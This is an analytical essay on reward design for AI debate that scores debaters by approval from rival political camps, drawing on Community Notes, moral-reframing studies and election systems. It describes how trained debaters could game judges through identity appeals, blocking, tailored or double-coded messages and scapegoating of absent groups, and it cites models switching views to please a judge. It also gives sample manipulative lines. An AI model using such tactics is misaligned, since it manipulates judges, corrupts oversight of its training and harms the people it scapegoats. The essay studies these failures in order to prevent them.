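
X has since given a version of its Grok model, CN Grok, extra training on Community Notes data to research and write notes. X's Community Writer, the largest AI note writer on the platform, uses this model. Miller and colleagues say that the training uses information about what people previously found helpful, but this doesn't establish that the reward was a predicted intercept. From 2 to 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed publicly, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings.

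These results are good, but they come from X's own team and are for a whole pipeline. One model picks posts that are likely to get a helpful note. CN Grok and the ordinary Grok 4.20 then each draft up to three notes, and several filters reject weak ones. Another model deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. Any of these steps could raise the success rate without CN Grok writing better notes.

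A model can also do well with raters from both camps without special training. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a prompted AI writer on X for three months and compared its notes with human ones using 108,169 ratings. They estimate that, on a 0-to-1 scale, neutral and left-leaning raters each scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only 0.01 higher. Averaging these gains would show a substantial improvement, but taking the minimum of the left and right gains would show almost none. A prompted model like this one is a useful baseline for models trained on cross-camp ratings.

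Feedback can also improve a text without changing the model. In X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), X's Keith Coleman also described the feature as a source of "continuous learning from community feedback". De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes and measured the change in intercept from one version to the next. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim helped most, which is encouraging for debate because an opponent's job is to make such challenges. But collaborative notes reached "helpful" status less often than notes by humans or AI alone, largely because too few people rated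 them.

The clearest published results from reinforcement learning on political balance come from Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on two sets of about 500 prompts. For one set, an AI judge rated only how helpful each answer was. For the other, it compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest balance score to answers midway between them. The reward was this score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an empty answer earned nothing however balanced it was. Phan and colleagues say that training on balance alone pushes a model toward hedging and refusal, while training on helpfulness alone pushes it to adopt whatever slant the user asks for.

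A different AI judge then tested the trained model on matched prompts about left- and right-wing subjects. The model's score for treating the two sides with similar rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of any frontier model in the comparison. But AI judges supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the results don't show whether voters on the left and right would approve of the trained model's answers. A debate designer could similarly multiply a debater's scores for cross-camp persuasion and for the substance of its argument, so that it has to do well on both.

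## Whether the reward discourages appeals to identity

The rewards in the previous section justify their complexity only if they make identity appeals a losing strategy. Ovadya (2022) gives the main argument that they would in *Bridging-Based Ranking*. Writing about social media feeds, he argues that a ranking rule affects what people produce as well as what they see. Attention brings money and status, so politicians and journalists learn to make whatever the feed promotes. For example, when YouTube switched its main measure of success from views to watch time, creators had a reason to make longer videos.

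Warnings about a malevolent enemy attract attention, so a feed that ranks by engagement rewards attacks on the other side. Under bridging, an insult that delights one side and repels the other is no longer rewarded, so people should write fewer of them. The argument looks even stronger for AI debate, because a debater in training has no incentive except the reward, while a politician who loses reach on one platform can still raise money from insults elsewhere.

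Ovadya argues for this effect but doesn't test it. He also admits that heavy-handed bridging might stifle activism, and that designers still need to learn to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict. In the ambulance-or-police debate, a debater arguing for medical teams may have to say that officers sometimes hurt people in crisis. Some R judges will resent this even if it's true and relevant.

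*Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives another reason to value approval from both sides. Suppose one group tends to believe a false claim and another tends to reject it. A reply that only the believers like probably doesn't correct the claim, and one that only the doubters like probably corrects it without changing any believer's mind. A reply that both groups like is more likely to correct the claim and change believers' minds. But this reasoning assumes that both groups approve for roughly the same reason, and a clever debater might please each group for a different reason.

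### Debaters that know who is judging

Ovadya's argument also assumes that debaters adapt to whoever decides the reward. Language models do this to some extent even without being trained to. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They then described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with its view, and asked it to choose which answer to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes.

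The models abandoned their own view far more often with such a description than without one. Facing an opponent didn't reliably prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 switched more often in debate.

However, the vindictive judge was fictional, and the real judge was another AI model instructed to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that models try to please a judge, but it doesn't show that this persuades the judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. They are also old models, and the experiment didn't train them on the verdicts.

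The judge's behaviour is another reason to reward debaters for shifting the judge's view instead of for winning the final verdict. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge picked the same answer about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs decided many of these debates, although on some dilemmas one answer may have been easier to defend.

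A debater can please a single judge by switching to that judge's side. With a panel of L and R judges, switching sides pleases one camp and annoys the other, so the debater would have to adapt its arguments instead.

### Using an identity appeal to win

The two toy cases below use invented numbers. Both camps start evenly split, so A's support is 0.5 in each. In the first case, A makes an identity appeal to L, such as the jibe about people who "cheer anything in a uniform". The appeal raises A's support by 0.4 in L and lowers it by 0.3 in R.

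If A's reward is the change in its average support across the two camps, A gets (0.4 − 0.3)/2 = 0.05 for the insult, even though it drives away most of R. (Using A's average minus B's, as in the previous section, would double every figure for the average here.) The shared-shift rule gives A nothing, because the camps moved in opposite directions. The own-minimum rule penalizes A for the insult, reducing its reward from 0.5 to 0.2.

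Under the shared-shift rule, an insult can also reduce a debater's reward. Suppose A presents good evidence, which raises its support by 0.2 in both camps, then adds an insult that gains another 0.2 in L and loses 0.1 in R. The insult raises A's reward from 0.20 to 0.25 under the average rule but lowers it from 0.20 to 0.10 under the shared-shift rule. A debater that has something useful to say should therefore learn to leave the insult out.

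The reward discourages an appeal to identity only if the appeal repels someone. If a flattering remark about L's traditions raises support in L by 0.2 and doesn't change support in R, A still earns 0.20 under shared shift, so training gives A no reason to drop the remark. Training also gives A no reason to keep it, unless the extra support in L helps later in the debate.

### Using an identity appeal to block

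In the second case, A's evidence has again raised A's support by 0.2 in both camps, to 0.7. B then tells the R judges, "The activists behind this plan have sneered at officers for years." This lowers A's support in R by 0.3, to 0.4, while its support in L stays at 0.7.

Under the average, A's gain falls from 0.20 to 0.05, so B's position improves by 0.15. Under shared shift, A's gain falls from 0.20 to 0, because R is now below its starting point while L is still above its own, so B's position improves by 0.20. Shared shift therefore rewards this identity appeal more than the average does, although it did not reward the one in the first case.

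B's incentive looks worse if the appeal also offends L. Suppose L judges dislike the remark about activists so much that A's support there rises by another 0.2. Under the average, B's position improves by only 0.05 because it loses support in L. Under shared shift, it still improves by 0.20. Ovadya's argument depends on a debater being penalized for repelling a camp, but a debater that aims only to block its opponent faces no such penalty.

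The table shows how much the debater making the appeal gains in each case (without the extra offence to L). The last row uses the compromise from the previous section.

| Reward | A's appeal to win | B's appeal to block |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average support | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Shared shift | 0 | +0.20 |
| Own minimum | −0.30 | 0 |
| Own minimum less a quarter of the opponent's | −0.20 | +0.075 |

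A cross-camp rule can therefore discourage identity appeals that debaters use to win and encourage those they use to keep an opponent from winning. Requiring a majority in both camps also rewards blocking an opponent.

Only the own-minimum reward gives B nothing for blocking. The remark lowers A's reward from 0.7 to 0.4 but leaves B's at 0.3, because B's lowest score comes from L judges both before and after it. B would have a reason to lower A's score if it benefited from A's loss in some other way, for example if the designer kept only the higher-scoring debater. The own-minimum reward also has the weaknesses described earlier, such as the risk of collusion.

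Blocking is also easier than winning, because A has to persuade both camps, while B only has to return one of them to its starting point and can choose whichever is easier. With six camps, B can choose the easiest of six. If debaters can always find a slogan that moves one camp back, most debates on partisan questions will end with no reward, and neither debater will learn to use evidence.

The order of speeches matters because A can't answer an appeal made in the last turn. When the models in the 2025 experiments spoke one after the other, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing. A designer should therefore have debaters write each round's statements simultaneously, or give A a final reply to anything new. Recording verdicts after every round would also help, since a camp that swings back after a statement with no new evidence is a sign of blocking. Human reviewers could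 then read that statement and deduct points for any identity appeal, although they would need a definition that reviewers from both camps apply in the same way.

### Pleasing each camp by different means

A debater can also look for an appeal that works on both camps, most simply by telling each camp something different. If L and R judges read separate texts, A can give L judges the jibe about uniforms and tell R judges, "Nobody who backs our officers should make them babysit the people downtown activists won't deal with." If each message gains 0.4, shared shift gives A a reward of 0.40, twice what it received for good evidence. Every judge should therefore read the same transcript. If judges can question a debater privately, it could again tailor what it says to each camp, unless the answers go to everyone.

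In a shared transcript, a debater can still use double-coded language, which means different things to different readers. For example, "The people who actually know these streets want this plan" appeals to identity without naming a group. An L judge may picture community organisers and an R judge officers on patrol. Each then feels that their own people support medical teams, and moves toward A.

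Unlike Community Notes, debate lets B counter this ambiguity by asking A which people it means. If A says organisers, it risks losing R, and if it says officers, it risks losing L and may also be wrong about what officers want. B has a good reason to ask, since under shared shift A gains nothing if it loses either camp. This defence is weaker when B benefits from the same ambiguity or has no turn left.

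Moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of its opponents' values, is harder to judge. The argument about officers waiting in emergency departments does this for R judges. A cross-camp reward is meant to produce arguments like this, but moral reframing can also work through flattery or disgust.

### Evidence on moral reframing

Most of this research uses Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals mainly endorse care and fairness, while conservatives put more weight on the other three than liberals do.

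People rarely reframe arguments to fit the other side's values on their own. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered a chance at a $50 bonus for success. Only 9% appealed to a more conservative value, while 74% appealed to liberal values and 34% contradicted conservative ones. When 84 conservatives wrote arguments to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, only 8% appealed to liberal values. A debater trained on cross-camp rewards might learn to appeal to the other side's values, a technique most human advocates overlook.

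The technique worked in several of their experiments, which measured attitudes on five-point scales:

- Liberals supported military spending more, by about half a point, after reading that the military helps disadvantaged people overcome poverty than after reading that it unites the nation. Conservatives' support didn't depend on which text they read.
- Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading about equal treatment. They also supported it about half a point more than conservatives who had read a history of skiing, so the patriotic text seems to have won people over, and the difference wasn't only that the usual argument put them off.
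- Conservatives supported the Affordable Care Act more, by about 0.4 points, after reading that uninsured people mean more "unclean, infected, and diseased Americans" than after reading that health coverage is a basic right. Liberals showed no significant difference.

In each case, a message that appealed to the opposing camp's values did better in that camp and not significantly worse in the other. The claim about the military and poverty gives a reason that opponents can check. The text about patriotic couples comes close to an identity appeal, since it works partly by including the couples in the reader's own group. The health text works largely through disgust at sick people. A cross-camp reward would favor all three messages without distinguishing between them.

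Later studies disagree about how reliable the effect is. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, call the earlier results mixed and use a design closer to the shared-shift rule. In 2018 they asked Americans about nine moral issues, then asked again about a week later, after some participants had read short arguments. The final sample had 375 people. The table shows the average change on a scale from −100 to 100.

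| Arguments read before the second survey | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| Care and fairness | +5.6 | +5.7 |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | −5.5 | +4.5 |

Arguments from care and fairness moved both camps, so rewarding shared shift would favor them. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity moved only conservatives. The fall among liberals wasn't significantly different from that among liberals who read no argument. A debater trained on results like these would learn to use moral arguments that both camps accept and to drop reasons that matter mainly to conservatives.

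This could disadvantage whoever argues for police in the running example, because that case relies more on order and authority. The rule treats the camps identically, but it might still favour answers whose best arguments come from care and fairness. A designer could check for this by having each debater argue each answer equally often and comparing the rewards for the two answers.

Other work gives more reason for caution. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* tested whether reframed arguments could reduce support for the two main candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. It concluded that the strategy can work, but in the second of its two studies, the predicted difference between liberals and conservatives was not significant on two of three measures and only marginally significant on the third.

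Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, attempted a preregistered replication of *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016), which tested moral framing on climate attitudes. In neither of their studies did environmental appeals based on conservative values bridge the divide between liberals and conservatives. This failure on one topic doesn't refute the results on military spending or marriage, but it suggests that appealing to the other camp's values doesn't reliably persuade them.

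Moral arguments may also affect how judges respond to later debates. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 4,756 American adults, using messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Both moral and nonmoral messages persuaded people, but the moral ones also made them less willing to compromise, while the nonmoral ones made them see the issue in less moral terms. A panel that hears hundreds of moral appeals could therefore become harder to persuade, which is a reason to bring in new judges regularly.

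All of these experiments used short texts that researchers wrote by hand. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts might find much stronger appeals, so these small and inconsistent effects are a poor guide to how much a trained debater's appeals could sway judges.

### What changed on Community Notes

Community Notes' switch from majority rule to bridging is the closest thing to a field test of Ovadya's argument. Bertani and colleagues fitted the same model of raters' viewpoints to data from the eight months before the change and the seven months after it, covering 8,805 English-language notes and 4,367 raters. Raters and notes formed two distinct clusters on the viewpoint scale before the change, and the clusters were less distinct afterwards.

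They also built a network of contributors for each period. It connected two people if one had rated the other's notes consistently enough to count as a positive or negative relationship. Two results point in different directions:

- Alignment measures how cleanly the network splits into two groups that support their own members and oppose the others. It fell from 0.740 to 0.649.
- Antagonism, the share of relationships that are negative, rose from 0.320 to 0.390.

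So contributors disliked one another's notes more often, but their dislikes followed the divide between camps less closely. New arrivals can't explain all of this pattern, because it was even stronger when the researchers limited the later network to contributors who were also present in the earlier period (alignment of 0.620 and antagonism of 0.446).

The rise in negative ratings could be a sign of blocking, since a hostile camp can keep a note off the site by rejecting it. Bertani and colleagues instead suggest that it came from the rule that new contributors had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that matched the eventual outcome. Spotting an obvious flaw is quicker than verifying a good note's sources, so rejecting bad notes was the faster way to earn that right. The study's data don't show which explanation is right.

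The study also cannot show that bridging caused the change. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began four days before the switch, and arguments about Ukraine divide raters partly along the axis that Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions. A large number of notes about the war could have weakened the left–right divide under any scoring rule, and Bertani and colleagues did not compare topics.

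The bigger gap is that nobody coded the notes' text for identity appeals. Raters may have become less partisan while writers kept writing the same way. The researchers asked outside evaluators to judge 80 notes from each period. The average score, on a scale from −100 to 100, rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.155). The study is mildly encouraging about how people behave under a bridging rule, but it provides little evidence about whether the rule drives out identity appeals.

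### Elections that reward support from other groups

Ovadya points out that an election is also a ranking system, and politicians have been rewarded for winning support across camps for much longer than note writers have. The political scientist Donald Horowitz has argued since the 1980s that ethnically divided countries should make politicians depend on votes from outside their own group, which he calls vote pooling. A candidate who needs outside voters has a reason not to insult them.

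Nigeria's 1979 constitution came close to a minimum rule. To win outright, a presidential candidate needed the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states. Because many ethnic groups are concentrated in particular states, no candidate could meet this requirement by appealing to only one group. But a candidate could still meet it while attacking a group concentrated in the remaining third of the states.

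Horowitz prefers the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating this until someone has a majority. A candidate from one group can then win with second preferences from another. The alternative vote is weaker than a cross-camp score because it requires an overall majority, not support in every group. Where one group makes up most of a constituency, its candidate may not need votes from any other group.

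Papua New Guinea used the alternative vote for its elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. Most candidates had a base in their own clan, but the political scientist Benjamin Reilly found that some also campaigned for second preferences among rival clans. After independence in 1975, the country switched to a system in which the candidate with the most votes wins. Candidates could then win with their own clan's votes, even if those were a small share of the total, and election violence grew. Reilly sees this as evidence for vote pooling. But independence also made a seat in parliament much more valuable, so the voting rule may not have been the main cause of the violence. Ranked ballots returned for the 2007 general election and have not ended it.

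Fiji is the critics' main example. Its 1997 constitution introduced the alternative vote, partly because of Horowitz's arguments. In the 1999 election, the moderate indigenous Fijian and Indo-Fijian parties that had negotiated the constitution ran as allies and lost badly. A coalition led by the Labour Party won, and Mahendra Chaudhry became the country's first Indo-Fijian prime minister. A coup removed him a year later.

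Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman, two of the strongest critics, argue that the system failed to reward moderation. Most voters accepted a ranking their party had filled in, and parties used these rankings tactically, sometimes placing a moderate rival below a more extreme party. This resembles blocking in a debate, since a party could direct transfers to stop its nearest competitor. Deals between party leaders also let votes cross ethnic lines without anyone having to persuade voters from the other group.

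Defenders of vote pooling reply that Fiji made little use of it. The constitution reserved 46 of the 71 seats, each for voters of a single ethnic category, so candidates for those seats could not gain votes from other groups. This is a fair reason not to treat Fiji as a decisive test, but the tactical rankings would be a problem even if every seat had been open to all voters.

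## Appeals to a common enemy and to shared prejudice

A cross-camp score penalises arguments that divide the camps on the panel, but an attack on somebody outside both camps may not divide them. An argument that unites rival camps by attacking such an outsider is a common-enemy appeal. Like Nigeria's 1979 election rule, the score doesn't protect people whose support isn't needed to win.

Such an appeal can earn a large reward. Suppose debater A gains ten points in each camp with a remark about an ambulance company that both dislike. Under the shared-shift rule, A earns 0.10 for the remark, compared with 0.04 for the argument about officers waiting in emergency departments.

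### Hostility, distrust and honest mistakes

Sometimes both camps are hostile to a group that has no judges on the panel. A debater arguing for police might say, "Most of these callers are drifters who came here for the free beds. Send nurses and twice as many will come." If most L and R judges look down on homeless people, this could persuade both camps without any evidence about who makes the calls. The target doesn't have to be vulnerable. "Nobody who wrote this plan has ever spent a night in this city" turns judges against outside consultants, although where the consultants live is irrelevant to injury rates.

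Distrust of an institution is harder to assess because the institution may have earned it. L judges might dislike the ambulance company for profiting from illness, while R judges might dislike it for depending on city contracts. If a debater says the company will pad every invoice, the company's record is some evidence for the claim. But a debater who knows nobody on the panel will defend the company has little reason to look for evidence about this contract.

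Judges in both camps can also be wrong without disliking anyone. Suppose one mental-health call in 5,000 ends in a serious attack on the responder, but after a widely reported stabbing most judges in both camps think the figure is one in 50. A debater arguing for sending police only has to mention the stabbing to persuade both camps. The transcript contains no insults, so a rule that removes insults wouldn't help.

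All of these arguments exploit a shared bias, an error that all the camps on the panel tend to make in the same direction.

### When agreement favours the falsehood

In this example with invented numbers, a judge from either camp accepts a true claim 60% of the time and an ordinary false claim 30% of the time. The judges decide independently, so one L judge and one R judge both accept a true claim with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and an ordinary false one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Requiring agreement helps here because a true claim is twice as likely as an ordinary false one to persuade a single judge, but four times as likely to persuade both.

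Now suppose judges in both camps accept a false claim about an outsider 70% of the time. The chance that both accept it is 0.49, so it outranks the true claim. It also wins under the average, the minimum and any other rule whose score rises with each camp's approval, because it has more support than the true claim in each camp.

Training could make such claims more common. If half of all claims are true and all the false ones are ordinary, 80% of the claims that both judges accept are true. If every false claim is instead about an outsider, the figure is 42%. A single judge would do slightly better, at 46%.

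A cross-camp score works much better against errors that point in opposite directions than against errors both camps share. If L judges accept a partisan falsehood 90% of the time and R judges accept it 10% of the time, an L judge and an R judge deciding independently will both accept it only 9% of the time.

Learning the divide from ratings doesn't solve the problem either. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) explains that systems that combine ratings from varied users need information on how varied those users are, to reduce correlated error from spam, manipulation or one very active group. On Community Notes, appealing to a prejudice shared by raters at both ends of the viewpoint scale raises a note's helpfulness score. In the earlier toy case with the realistic baseline, if 85% of each camp liked a note for mocking an outsider, it would have a viewpoint factor of zero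 and an intercept of 0.44, high enough for publication.

### Why more judges from the same camps don't help

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that the majority of a large enough jury will almost certainly be right if jurors decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each juror is more likely to be wrong, the majority will almost certainly be wrong too. The table uses the acceptance rates above to show how often a claim wins a majority in both camps.

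| Judges in each camp | True claim | Ordinary false claim | False claim about an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 9% | 49% |
| 5 | 47% | 3% | 70% |
| 25 | 72% | Under 0.1% | 97% |

Adding judges to the panel therefore makes it better at rejecting ordinary falsehoods but worse at rejecting falsehoods about outsiders. A designer who tested the panel only on ordinary claims would conclude that the larger panel was safer.

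Correlated errors also limit how much extra judges help. Suppose half of the false claims are about outsiders, and judges accept 70% of those and 30% of the rest, or 50% overall. When one judge wrongly accepts a claim, it is probably about outsiders, so other judges are likely to accept it too. The correlation between two judges' verdicts on false claims is 0.16, which is the variance due to the type of claim (0.04) divided by the total variance of a verdict (0.25).

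If *n* judges' errors have correlation *ρ*, their average verdict is about as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. With *ρ* = 0.16, 100 judges are worth about six independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 6.25. The 2026 call for solutions to judge hacking warned about this problem. The panel needs judges who don't share the same error, so adding a third camp that does share it wouldn't help.

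### What advocates and critics of bridging say

Ovadya and Thorburn warn that bridging may be "too neutral a goal" because bridges can form around harmful opinions, such as a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority that some people on the left and some on the right share. They conclude that designers may need "additional constraints" on which kinds of bridging to encourage, but they don't specify any. They also say that bridging alone may be too neutral where the quality of information matters far more than mutual understanding, as it does in debates about facts.

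Critics of bridging algorithms mostly worry about problems other than shared prejudice. Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, argues that optimising for bridging could soften or silence dissent, and that an algorithm whose decisions can't be explained might violate protections for minority groups. The second point is close to the problem, but he doesn't discuss rival camps uniting against a minority. *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, lists vague agreements, a shortage of common ground and tools that are hard to use, but not shared prejudice. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, object that a simple version of bridging can push controversial subjects down the ranking.

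A common-enemy appeal brings L and R together by turning them against somebody else. The word "bridging" is part of the difficulty, because it suggests that bringing groups together is the opposite of turning them against outsiders. YES! Magazine's *The Building Bridges Issue* (2019) calls turning against outsiders "breaking" and defines it as the antithesis of bridging.

### Research on shared identities and threats

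Psychologists have studied whether rival groups get on better when they have a common in-group identity, meaning that they see themselves as members of one larger group. Kessler and Mummendey (2001), in *Is there any scapegoat around?*, surveyed East Germans three times after German unification, with West Germans as a comparison group. Conflict between East and West Germans was greater when people thought of themselves as East or West Germans, while conflict with foreigners was greater when they thought of themselves simply as Germans. Kessler and Mummendey call recategorising people into a larger group a "2-edged instrument".

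This suggests that a debater's appeal to "everyone who lives in this city" could make judges less partisan but more hostile to people from elsewhere. But the effect varies. *The Psychological Effects and Influencing Factors Of Common Ingroup Identity*, a review, finds both benefits and harms and calls for repeated tests of the contradictory results.

Experiments on shared threats go back to Muzafer Sherif's work in the 1950s. Early studies found that members of rival groups liked one another more when their groups faced a common threat, but participants often had to cooperate against it, so cooperation might have produced the effect. In *Unite against* (2019), Flade, Klar and Imhoff tested whether merely reading about a common threat makes people pay less attention to group boundaries.

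Participants saw statements, each paired with the speaker's face or name, and then took a surprise test on who had said what. Someone who has forgotten the speaker but remembers the speaker's group will tend to pick another member of that group. The researchers used these mistakes to estimate the chance that people remembered the group when they couldn't remember the individual. The table gives the estimates from Flade's dissertation, *Characterizing social categorization*, which reports the same four studies in full.

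| Participants | Groups of speakers | Comparison topic | Common threat | Memory for group (comparison / threat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 Americans | Black and white | Everyday life | Islamist terrorism | 0.35 / 0.14 |
| 144 Americans | Black and white | Racism | Islamist terrorism | 0.64 / 0.11 |
| 101 people at a German university | Men and women | Varied neutral topics | Islamist terrorism | 0.53 / 0.25 |
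| 168 Israeli Jews and Arabs | Jewish and Arab | Everyday habits | Cancer | 0.32 / 0.09 |

The second study probably overstates the effect, because reading about racism may have made race more noticeable. The Israeli study split its participants among four topics, one of which, student life, was meant to represent a shared goal. That topic had no clear effect compared with everyday habits (0.26 against 0.32). Flade suggests that the statements may not have conveyed a goal that people had to achieve together.

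These four studies belong to a programme of 11, and some of the others found no significant effect. Across all 11, the average reduction was 0.38 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.60. Results varied widely, and in two studies, reading an essay or watching a video about a threat before the memory task had no clear effect. The average is more credible because it includes the unsuccessful studies, but it isn't an independent replication, since all 11 come from one programme.

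In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Flade adds that the effect occurred even when the threat didn't directly affect the participants. The effect also didn't require the speakers to cooperate or like one another. This suggests that a debater could make party membership less noticeable just by talking about a common threat.

The studies measured memory mistakes. None used political parties or tested whether people accept a bad argument because it attacks a common enemy. *Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025) also finds that the existing relations between groups affect whether a common threat promotes cooperation between them. The research makes it plausible that common-enemy appeals work, but a designer can't use it to estimate how many points one would gain on a panel of L and R judges.

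### Seating the targeted group

The obvious remedy is to give the group under attack its own camp. Suppose its members accept the false claim about themselves 10% of the time and judge true claims as L and R judges do. The chance that three judges, one from each camp, all accept the false claim is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.049, well below the 0.6³ = 0.216 for a true claim.

A debater can respond to a new camp of judges by attacking someone else. If the designer adds a camp of homeless judges, the debater can blame the consultants, and if the designer adds a camp of consultants too, it can blame the neighbouring county. To keep up, the designer could read the transcripts first, identify whom they attack, and then ask members of that group for a second set of verdicts. This would be slow and expensive, but feasible for a sample of debates.

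The targeted group can also block true accusations. If the ambulance company did overcharge the city, L and R judges might each accept this 80% of the time and company employees 10% of the time. The three-way score would be 0.064, barely higher than the score for the false claim. A contractor shouldn't be able to veto evidence of its own fraud, even if it seems fair to give homeless people a say about claims that they fake illness. When both camps overestimate a rare risk, there may be no targeted group to add as judges.

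### Adding judges from other countries

Foreign judges are unlikely to have a grudge against a local ambulance company. If they accept the false claim about it 30% of the time, the three-way score falls to 0.147, below the 0.216 for a true claim. With these numbers, adding foreign judges helps only if they accept the false claim less than about 44% of the time.

Foreign judges may not resist appeals to prejudices that are common in many countries, such as contempt for homeless people, or to fears that a vivid story can produce anywhere. They will also know less about the city, so they might reject true claims that residents would recognise. And they have no obvious right to decide how residents should weigh public order against care. A designer could ask them to judge only factual claims, such as how often callers attack responders, and leave the final choice to judges from the city.

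### Rating arguments for attacks on absent parties

A text classifier, or a separate group of raters, could flag arguments that blame a group that has no members on the judging panel. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* describes experimental scores from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that rate comments for related qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoned argument. The paper predicts that good bridging will need both content ratings like these and approval from varied users.

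In the invented example, deducting slightly more than 0.13 for an attack on an absent party would put the false claim below the true one. But a true accusation would lose the same amount, so debaters would have less reason to name a party that is at fault. They might also learn to write "people who aren't from around here" instead of naming a group. The classifier would also miss the stabbing story, because it doesn't attack a group.

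ICIP warns that it isn't always possible to know why a classifier gave a text its score, which makes classifiers less suitable where fairness and transparency are critical. It therefore seems safer to flag the transcript for human reviewers than to deduct points automatically. The reviewers could check whether the debater gave any evidence for the accusation.

### Letting the opponent expose the appeal

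As with double-coded language, the opponent can challenge the appeal. If A calls the callers drifters, B can ask what share of them moved to the city recently, and if A mentions the stabbing, B can answer that serious attacks happen on one call in 5,000. In the numerical example, B only has to reduce acceptance of the false claim below 60% in both camps, or below about 51% in one, for the true claim to rank higher.

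Simply Psychology's *Does confronting prejudice reduce intergroup bias?* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 experiments by Wood and colleagues, which found that confronting prejudice reduced bias between groups by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.54), although the effects varied. But reducing a judge's bias may not change the verdict, and an AI debater with a reward at stake may seem less sincere than a person who objects to a slur.

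The opponent's incentives are a bigger problem. B may lose support in both camps by defending a group that both dislike. B could instead offer a different enemy, for example by telling the judges that lawyers for the police union are the ones who really benefit from the current system. If a correction gains B five points in each camp and a new scapegoat gains ten, B will learn from a zero-sum reward to find scapegoats. Both debaters might then spend their turns competing over whom to blame.

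Human reviewers could give a debater credit for showing that an accusation is false or irrelevant. For the misjudged risk, B's reply is probably the best of these remedies, because a reliable figure directly addresses the mistake. For hostility toward an absent group, the designer should also have members of that group judge a sample of debates, because B may never have an incentive to defend the group.

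### When the outsider really is responsible

A common-enemy argument can be a good one. Suppose the same ambulance company would staff the medical teams, and auditors have found that it billed the city for hundreds of trips it never made. A debater arguing for police should mention this, because it bears on what the plan would cost. The argument isn't wrong just because both camps may enjoy hearing it. If the city hospital staffed the teams instead, the company's fraud would be irrelevant, however well documented.

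Rival camps can also have good reason to make joint demands of outsiders, as the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders did. The world leaders they addressed were absent but had power the participants lacked. An automatic penalty for criticising absent parties could discourage such agreements.

A designer can test how much an argument depends on dislike of the accused by changing the accused's name. One set of judges reads that auditors found false invoices from an ambulance company the judges dislike, and a similar set reads the same account with an invented company name. If support for the debater's answer is 70% with the real name and 65% with the invented one, the invoices probably explain most of it. If support falls to 35%, the name probably matters more than the invoices. A company's past record is legitimate evidence, so both versions should describe the same record.

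## Accuracy when the evidence favours one camp

On some partisan questions, one camp has the facts right and the other doesn't. Suppose city records show that fewer people get hurt when medical teams answer mental-health calls. L judges will tend to believe this because it suits their side, and R judges will tend to doubt it. The claim then gets a low cross-camp score even though it is true and relevant. How much this matters depends on how many false claims the scoring rule also stops, and on whether the true claims it penalises come mostly from one side.

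### What agreement gains and loses

Precision is the share of endorsed claims that are true, and coverage is the share of true claims that the panel endorses. An example with invented rates illustrates how they trade off. One judge from each camp independently assesses 100 true claims and 100 false ones, all of which favour camp L. The L judge accepts 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, while the R judge accepts 30% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones.

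| Verdicts | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| Only L accepts | 63 | 57 | 53% |
| Only R accepts | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Neither accepts | 7 | 38 | 16% |

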